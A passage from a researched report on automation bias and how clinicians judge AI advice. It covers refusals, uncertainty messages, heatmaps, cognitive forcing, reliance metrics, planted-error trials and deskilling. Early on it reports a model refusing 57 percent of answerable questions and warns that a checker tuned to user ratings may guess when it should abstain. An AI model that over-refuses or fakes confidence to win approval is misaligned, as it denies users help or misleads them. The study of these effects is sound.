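A wider range or a longer list of possible answers expresses more uncertainty. A developer can use past cases to set the length of each list so that it includes the right diagnosis 95 percent of the time, with one diagnosis for easy cases and several for hard ones. That rate is an average over cases similar to the past ones, and it may be much lower for unfamiliar cases. A list leaves the choice to the doctor, but in an earlier experiment, people who saw an AI's two most likely answers tended to anchor on the first. None of the experiments described here compared ranges or longer lists with the other ways of expressing uncertainty.

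When a checker declines to answer, people can't adopt a wrong answer from it, but they dislike being refused. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 AI responses each. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and about half of its other answers were false. People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

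Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When the AI refused two questions, adding a reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four questions, the increase was small and not significant. A vendor that tunes a checker to maximize user ratings could therefore end up with one that guesses when it should refuse to answer.

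In the experiment, refusals did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate to participants. This is disappointing for vendors hoping to earn trust through caution, but it also means that refusals did not make people less critical of the remaining false answers. Participants only rated responses, so the experiment does not show whether refusals would change their decisions.

Refusing too often also wastes what the model knows. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but refused 57 percent of the questions it should have answered. It makes most sense for a checker to abstain when essential information is missing or the case is outside what the developers tested. If the checker has weak but real evidence, it is usually better to report it and state how uncertain it is.

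### Sample messages

Hedging a correct objection can do harm, because it gives a confident doctor a reason to dismiss the objection. A doctor who reads "possibly a dissection" might go ahead with a blood thinner, even though a 10 percent chance of a dissection would justify a scan first. The checker's message should therefore give a next step that is safe whichever diagnosis is right.

The samples below also give a rough frequency, when the checker has one, and the evidence behind it. The frequency should come from the checker's results on similar past cases. No experiment has tested these exact messages, so a hospital should try them with its own doctors first.

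- **High confidence:** "Aortic dissection, about 95 in 100. The CT scan shows a tear in the wall of the aorta, marked on the image. Do not give the blood thinner."
- **Middling confidence:** "Aortic dissection or heart attack, about equally likely. Blood pressure is 42 points lower in the left arm, but a narrowed artery could also cause this. Hold the blood thinner until a CT scan."
- **Low confidence:** "Not enough information to tell a dissection from a heart attack. The chart has no blood pressure for the left arm. Measure it, and hold the blood thinner until you have the result."

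## Whether explanations and enforced reflection help people judge advice

An explanation gives the checker's reasons for its answer. It may make the advice more believable, so that people accept more of it whether or not it is right. It may also let people check the advice faster, and only this second effect helps them catch mistakes.

If the checker tells the doctor treating the chest pain patient that its diagnosis "takes account of age, symptoms and vital signs", a dissection sounds better supported, but the doctor has nothing specific to verify. If the checker instead cites the blood pressure readings from the patient's two arms, the doctor can look them up.

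Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. This matters less if the doctor can check the evidence directly, since the arm readings point to a dissection however the model reached its diagnosis. But a doctor who wants to know whether the model is relying on something irrelevant, such as the patient's weight, needs an explanation that reflects what the model did.

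### Whether people inspect explanations

The usual argument for explanations is that a wrong answer often rests on bad evidence or a faulty step, and a person who sees the flaw will reject the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

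The argument assumes that people inspect each explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) doubt this in *To Trust or to Think*, because inspection takes effort. They suggest that people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of it.

People probably both evaluate an AI's advice and defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted a finding they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

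*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate. But like Danry's experiment with questions, the study used only correct advice, so clinicians would also have improved if the explanations had simply made them more trusting.

### Two studies of heatmaps

In medical imaging, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three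 with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. Another predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, as one of the researchers told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Each model's flaw was visible in its heatmap to anyone who looked at it and understood it.

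| Accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate without AI and 11.3 points less accurate with the biased AI. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant gain (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Many may therefore not have realized what a highlighted collarbone meant.

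A 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane, seems to contradict this result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the altered ratings.

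| When the AI's rating appeared | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's own | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After the radiologist's own | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The type of error may explain the different results. Pesapane's team altered the ratings but not the model, so the heatmaps probably still reflected the model's original analysis. A radiologist could notice that the map did not fit the rating. When a model makes its own mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the answer and the map, so they are more likely to agree.

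Pesapane's readers were also specialists, while Jabbour's were mostly generalists, but this difference alone does not explain the conflict well. Heatmaps helped the least experienced of Pesapane's readers most, cutting the rate at which they followed wrong advice from 41.7 to 20.0 percent when the AI's rating came first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* likewise reports that marks on chest X-rays significantly helped physicians who were not radiologists but made little difference to radiologists.

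The order of the phases is a more serious problem. Everyone used heatmaps last, after a session with an AI that was wrong unusually often. After a month's gap, people may have forgotten particular images but still remember that the AI was unreliable. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to see heatmaps or not.

With only six readers, the results are also less certain than 180 decisions per condition might suggest, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. The researchers' adjusted analysis found that heatmaps lowered the odds of following wrong advice by 44 percent when the AI came first. That would reduce the rate from 36 to about 24 percent, a smaller effect than the drop to 18 percent in the raw counts.

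The AI-first rates also lack a baseline. A radiologist who gives a rating one category off may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. Pesapane's readers were wrong on about 14 percent of the unaltered cases when they worked unaided, so some of the errors counted as following the AI were probably their own. This is less of a problem for the AI-second result, which includes only cases in which readers abandoned a correct first answer.

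Jabbour's study deserves more weight because of its size and random assignment. Its results also conflict less with Pesapane's than they seem to. If heatmaps had undone half of the biased AI's harm, clinicians would have gained 5.7 points, which is within Jabbour's confidence interval. Heatmaps may therefore provide some protection, but a hospital shouldn't count on them to reveal a biased model.

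Heatmaps may not add much to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and understandability, but those ratings can't show whether heatmaps improve decisions.

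### Explanations in words

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which may be easier to understand than a heatmap but also more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make people more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. With persuasive explanations, people also took longer, and their times varied more.

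Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent but left their confidence almost unchanged. Seeing an explanation then raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8 percent.

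Explanations worked much better on problems from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each solved ten logic problems with help from an AI that was right on six. The table compares people who saw only the AI's answer with those who also saw its explanation.

| | Answer only | Answer and AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
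| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

With explanations, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, and they outperformed the AI, which was 60 percent accurate. If the explanations had only made the AI more believable, people should have corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers. The explanations probably helped because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the text of the problem, which is easier than comparing a verbal description with a grid of abstract shapes.

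But the AI's explanations can't have helped only because people could check them, since explanations written by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent. Participants found the AI's explanations clearer, which may also have helped. The groups were small, and even with the AI's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Another experiment supports tying explanations to something the reader can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with an AI, and explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. The AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

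### Showing the evidence itself

A checker can also show its sources and let people draw their own conclusions. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people, who judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw each verdict with the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two source documents. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

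Participants named the documents as the most useful source of information regardless of whether the AI was right, how certain it was, or whether they had an explanation. But those with explanations used the documents less, turning to them mainly when the explanation seemed incomplete or flawed. People who trusted the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

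People can read an explanation instead of the evidence it summarizes. This saves time when the summary is accurate, but a summary can leave out the sentence that shows the AI's verdict is wrong, and the people who trust the AI most are the least likely to find that sentence.

The result relies partly on what people reported using, and such reports can be unreliable, as with the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. The researchers also changed the task after a preliminary study in which people often read the documents and ignored the AI. In the main experiment, participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, rather than to decide whether the claim was true. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people evaluate an AI than about how well they check facts.

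Participants could open the documents on the same screen, and this convenience probably matters a great deal. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which listing sources reduced over-reliance, even though people clicked on them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The links may have helped mainly by making correct answers look credible. A checker that cites a guideline should therefore display the relevant sentence, not just a link to a long document.

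### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check advice by weighing costs against benefits, though not necessarily consciously. In a simple version of this account, checking pays if:

share of advice that is wrong × chance that a check finds the error × cost of leaving the error > cost of the check

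An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the advice easy or reliable enough to be worthwhile. If understanding the explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people have no more reason to check than before.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations help people judge advice. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start. A simulated AI advised them and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw the path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

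The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") had no such effect, probably because following the directions square by square is tedious. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was lower when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

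If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always finds the error, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one. If the AI is wrong one time in 50, each check is worth a tenth as much, which may partly explain why people are more prone to automation bias with highly accurate systems.

The account also fits the logic problems, where explanations gave people steps to verify, and Jabbour's heatmaps, which were quick to look at but did not show whether the patient had pneumonia. But mazes are an unusually favorable test, because a path from start to exit proves that the answer is right, and one that crosses a wall proves that the explanation is wrong. Few medical explanations offer such proof. A doctor who confirms the difference between the arm readings still has to judge whether a dissection or a narrowed artery caused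 it.

People may also fail to check advice for reasons other than the effort outweighing the benefit. Imposed accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots in Mosier's experiments, although being answerable for mistakes should increase the benefit of checking. The pilots had several tasks at once, whereas the maze participants had only one, and higher stakes may do little to make people check when their attention is on something else.

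### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before accepting an answer, so they can't accept advice without effort. The step can be a delay, a checklist or a required reason. People can also be asked to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues compared three forms in an experiment, with 199 people in the final analysis. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. In the others, the AI failed to recognize that ingredient, so an attentive person could notice that the ingredient was missing from the AI's list.

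In the forcing designs, people had to request the AI's advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The middle row was calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
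| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Enforced reflection more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because the AI was right in most cases and people were slightly less accurate on those. If accuracy on each type of case stayed the same, enforced reflection would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 percent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by two to three percentage points.

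Enforced reflection may have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them accept less advice overall. They followed wrong advice 48 percent of the time instead of 64, a drop of 16 points, while their accuracy when the advice was right fell by only about five points. But this comparison makes enforced reflection look better than it was. The fall in accuracy understates how much good advice people rejected, because someone who ignores right advice can still reach the same answer alone.

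The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2 to 11 percent among those high in this trait. Among those low in it, the increase from 3 to 6 percent was not statistically significant. But forcing helped both groups find the ingredient itself, raising the share who did so from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group, so the gap in benefits was specific to the harder task of getting both right.

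When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average difference in liking was small and not significant (3.62 out of 5 for forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate explanations). However, people high in need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less, even though they gained the most from them.

More recent experiments give little reason to think that any form of cognitive forcing reliably helps people tell good advice from bad. Committing to an answer first helped Yan's student teachers resist misleading advice but brought no significant overall gain in Kokje's face-matching study. People in Kunar's experiment missed more cancers when they saw advice only on request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that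 too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

Buçinca and colleagues propose enforcing reflection only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A 30-second wait would add more than eight hours across 1,000 cases, but 50 minutes if applied to only 100 of them. Using the AI's uncertainty to choose those cases works only if that uncertainty is informative, which it often isn't.

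A hospital could choose which decisions require a pause by how much harm a mistake would do. Before a doctor orders a blood thinner for a patient with chest pain, the software could show the blood pressure readings from both arms and require a brief explanation for the difference. This makes the doctor stop before a dangerous step and puts the evidence on the same screen. A doctor who gives a specific reason has probably checked something, which a required 30-second wait doesn't ensure.

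## Measuring whether people still judge for themselves

If a hospital makes doctors pause or give a reason before accepting an AI checker's advice, it needs to know whether they now weigh the advice or just take longer to accept it. Under wholesale deference, a person's own judgment stops affecting the result, so a good test measures whether it still does. Agreement with the AI, reported trust and overall accuracy are the easiest figures to collect, but all three can be the same whether or not people still judge for themselves.

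### What agreement, trust and accuracy miss

Two people, or a person and an AI, can agree often without influencing each other. The person and the AI in the earlier example, who are right 75 and 85 percent of the time, would agree on about 68 percent of cases if they judged separately. If each were right 95 percent of the time, they would agree on about 90 percent. High agreement can therefore come from two good judges working separately, while a person who rejects all advice unread can produce low agreement with no more judgment than it takes to accept everything.

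Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also asked people for subjective ratings, such as their trust in the AI or their confidence. But people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Among the physicians who tested an invented drug in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, opinions of the AI did not predict how often they followed it.

Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the studies. But in the same example, someone who weighed the AI's advice as well as the physicians in a 2026 study did would have almost the same accuracy as someone who always deferred to it. Accuracy also rises when a vendor improves the model, even if its users have stopped looking at the cases.

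### Counting what happens in conflicts

A person's response to advice is easiest to see when they have recorded an answer and the AI then gives a different one. The rates H and F from the accuracy formula describe what they do next:

H = switches to right advice ÷ conflicts in which the AI was right

F = switches to wrong advice ÷ conflicts in which the AI was wrong

A low H means under-reliance, and a high F means over-reliance. Neither is enough alone, because a person can lower F to zero by ignoring the AI. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into d′, the measure of discrimination used in earlier sections, and c, a measure of general readiness to accept advice:

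d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing, and that they accept it if it passes a cut-off, c. Right advice is on average d′ standard deviations more convincing than wrong advice. The value of c is positive if the person is reluctant to accept advice and negative if they accept it readily.

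Suppose a hospital compares two designs for a checker on a task with two possible answers. Each design produces 80 conflicts, and the AI is right in 50 of them.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (H) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (F) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Correct final answers | 41 of 80 | 35 of 80 |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.13 |
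| c | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Design B would look better in a study that measured only over-reliance, because it cuts the adoption of wrong advice by almost half. But people using it also reject more correct advice, answer six fewer questions correctly and are worse at telling correct advice from wrong. The design has mainly made them more reluctant to change their answers.

Both designs do worse than blind deference, which would give 50 correct answers. With a d′ of 0.27, even the best cut-off would barely improve on that, because people would accept nearly all the advice. With a d′ of 1, the best cut-off would give about 57 correct answers. A design that improves discrimination can therefore help people get more answers right than they would by always deferring, whereas one that only changes c mostly moves them between ignoring the AI and obeying it.

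The difference in d′ between the two designs could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need roughly 6,000 conflicts per design to detect a difference that small reliably, and more if each person contributed many of them. Few of the experiments described so far have close to that many, so their results on discrimination are less certain than those on how readily people accept advice.

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, the average rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. For the physicians in the 2026 study, d′ was 0.74 and c was almost exactly zero. The physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong and much more willing to accept advice.

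If a person never switches or always does, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. When a task has more than two possible answers, a person can also switch to one that neither they nor the AI had given, and researchers should count those cases separately.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree on which cases to count, and Raees and Papangelis found three approaches. Ten of the studies took what they call the traditional view and compared the AI's answer with the person's final answer. Another ten took the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, and counted only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The remaining two took the dominance view, introduced by Cabitza and colleagues the same year, and assessed whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person.

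The table shows how each view classifies the eight possible combinations.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
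| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

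The first row matters most. Suppose people using design A also made 20 mistakes that the AI happened to share, and kept their answers. Under the traditional view, they over-relied in 29 of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong, or 58 percent. Under the appropriateness view, the rate is 9 of 30, or 30 percent, because the 20 shared mistakes are excluded as ones the AI did not cause. The traditional figure makes people who are bad at the task look more deferential.

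The appropriateness view is therefore the best of the three for measuring whether people still judge for themselves. Its two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, equal H and 1 − F in a two-answer task. But it leaves out cases where the AI agrees with a person's wrong answer, which may stop the person from rechecking it. The dominance view includes those cases, but its labels are unfamiliar. For example, switching to a correct answer counts as "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes.

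The choice of denominator can change a result as much as the choice of view. The nine harmful switches under design A are 30 percent of the conflicts in which the AI was wrong but 11 percent of all conflicts. If the 80 conflicts came from 250 cases, the nine switches are less than 4 percent of all cases. A reader can't compare over-reliance rates from two studies without knowing both denominators.

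### Advice about numbers

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumor cells, then settles on 30 percent after seeing the AI's estimate of 40 percent, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist stayed at 20 percent and 1 if they adopted the AI's figure. The formula gives no result when the advice matches the first estimate.

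If a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the AI's advice is 0.5, which averages the two estimates. The best weight is higher if the AI is more accurate. For example, it is 0.8 if the AI's typical error is half the person's and the errors are still independent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in research on advice, people usually move only about 30 percent of the way toward it, a weight of about 0.3.

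Researchers need to calculate separately the weight people give to accurate and inaccurate advice, because an overall average does not show whether people distinguish between the two. If both kinds are equally common, someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.5 has the same average as someone who gives accurate advice 0.9 and inaccurate advice 0.1.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session came with a ten-second countdown. With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

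To count reversed judgments, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7 percent, a pathologist who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side with the AI. In another 29, a pathologist who had been wrong alone ended up on the right side with the AI. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones at this threshold.

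The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. The pathologists also became more confident with the AI, and when they were more confident, they had tended to move closer to its answer. An organization that treated confidence as a sign of independent judgment would have been misled.

Rosbach and colleagues note that 7 percent is within the range of 6 to 11 percent from earlier medical studies. But the 7 percent is a share of all aided assessments, not just those where the pathologist was right and the AI wrong. F, the rate among those cases, must be higher.

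A bigger problem is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. Estimating tumor cells by eye is imprecise, so some pathologists' estimates would have crossed the 25 percent line between sessions anyway, sometimes landing on the AI's side by chance. The same problem affects the study's estimate of how much weight pathologists gave the AI (0.44, compared with 0.55 for their own first estimate). Because the AI's figures and the pathologists' second estimates both tend to be near the truth, the statistical model would probably have given the AI some weight even if nobody had seen its figures. A group that made both estimates unaided would show how much of the apparent influence was real.

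### Planted errors

A good AI makes few mistakes, so researchers may wait a long time to see how people respond to one unless they plant errors. Airport security uses a similar method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and reveals the test once the screener has responded.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, describes a trial from the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three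 of the six cases.

| | Sound advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three cases, they lowered the reasoning score on those by 23 to 28 points.

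Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of misinformation, not of a bias specific to automation. A doctor who reads a wrong opinion from a respected colleague may also misdiagnose the patient, and nobody would call that automation bias. They are right, because every physician in the trial had advice from the same AI.

To settle whether the harm comes from the misinformation itself or from its AI source, researchers would need a control group that receives the same wrong recommendations, in the same words, under the name of a human colleague. If those physicians also scored about 73 percent, the harm would come from the misinformation. If they scored clearly higher, something about the AI as a source would be making the errors harder to resist. Researchers would also need to give sound advice under both names, because an AI label could make people accept more advice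 of every kind. In Lu, Wang and Yin's experiments with film reviews, labelling a further opinion as human or AI made no significant difference. This gives some support to the misinformation explanation, though the task was easy and little was at stake.

The trial also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show whether the planted errors left physicians worse off than having no AI. Physicians with flawed advice did worse than those with sound advice, but part of the gap may be because they had useful help on three cases instead of six. The training did not make physicians immune to flawed advice, but because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

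Following bad advice harms the patient whether it comes from AI or from a person, so the dispute matters to a hospital mainly because it affects the remedy. If doctors are no more vulnerable to errors from AI than to errors from people, teaching them about automation bias will help less than giving them advice with evidence they can check.

A test with errors in half of the cases also contains far more than a working checker would make. Participants who notice several may become suspicious, and the test then overstates how careful they would be at work. Planted errors should be fairly rare and resemble mistakes the AI really makes. For a drafted letter or summary, which has no single right answer, testers can insert a few factual mistakes and count how many remain in the version the person approves. These tests should be run in training sessions or on past cases, where a missed error cannot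 harm a patient.

### Retesting people without the AI

People may respond well to advice now and still gradually lose the ability to work without it. H and F may not show the loss until it is well advanced. Researchers can detect it by taking the AI away and testing people again, but they need a way to separate the AI's effect from other changes over the same period.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The clinics then switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth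 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different in ways the records did not capture. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University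 of London warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that AI may not be the only cause of the decline.

When doctors used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier. This is further evidence that something besides lost skill had probably changed, unless the AI was useless or harmful even while it was on. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same.

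*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
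|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

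Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who often have AI help may pay less attention on days without it, then recover once they know it is gone. If so, the Polish result reflects a lapse of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill, though the effect on patients examined on days without AI would be the same.

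Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after clinics introduced AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six people. The evidence so far does not establish that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy, but the Polish result is serious enough that clinics should keep checking for it.

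### When AI teaches people and when it makes them alike

AI can also improve people's unaided work. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with medical students at a large Chinese hospital. The students attended a lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether spots on 30 chest scans were lung cancer. The correct answers came from surgery or three years of follow-up. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

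In one experiment, 240 students judged the last 15 scans without AI. Accuracy was 78 percent among those who had never had its help, 82 percent among those who had seen its estimated chance of cancer during the workshop, and 88 percent among those who had used it on the first 15 scans. The students who had its help had evidently learned from it, perhaps because its mostly correct answers worked as labelled examples. But the test came immediately afterwards, and these beginners had more to learn and less skill to lose than the Polish doctors.

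In the other experiment, the researchers varied whether 336 students had the AI in the workshop, while judging the scans, or both. They also used the results to simulate committees in which two students judge a scan and a third breaks any tie. If all three tend to miss the same cancers, the committee is hardly better than one student.

| AI available | One student | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
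|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| In the workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| While judging only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
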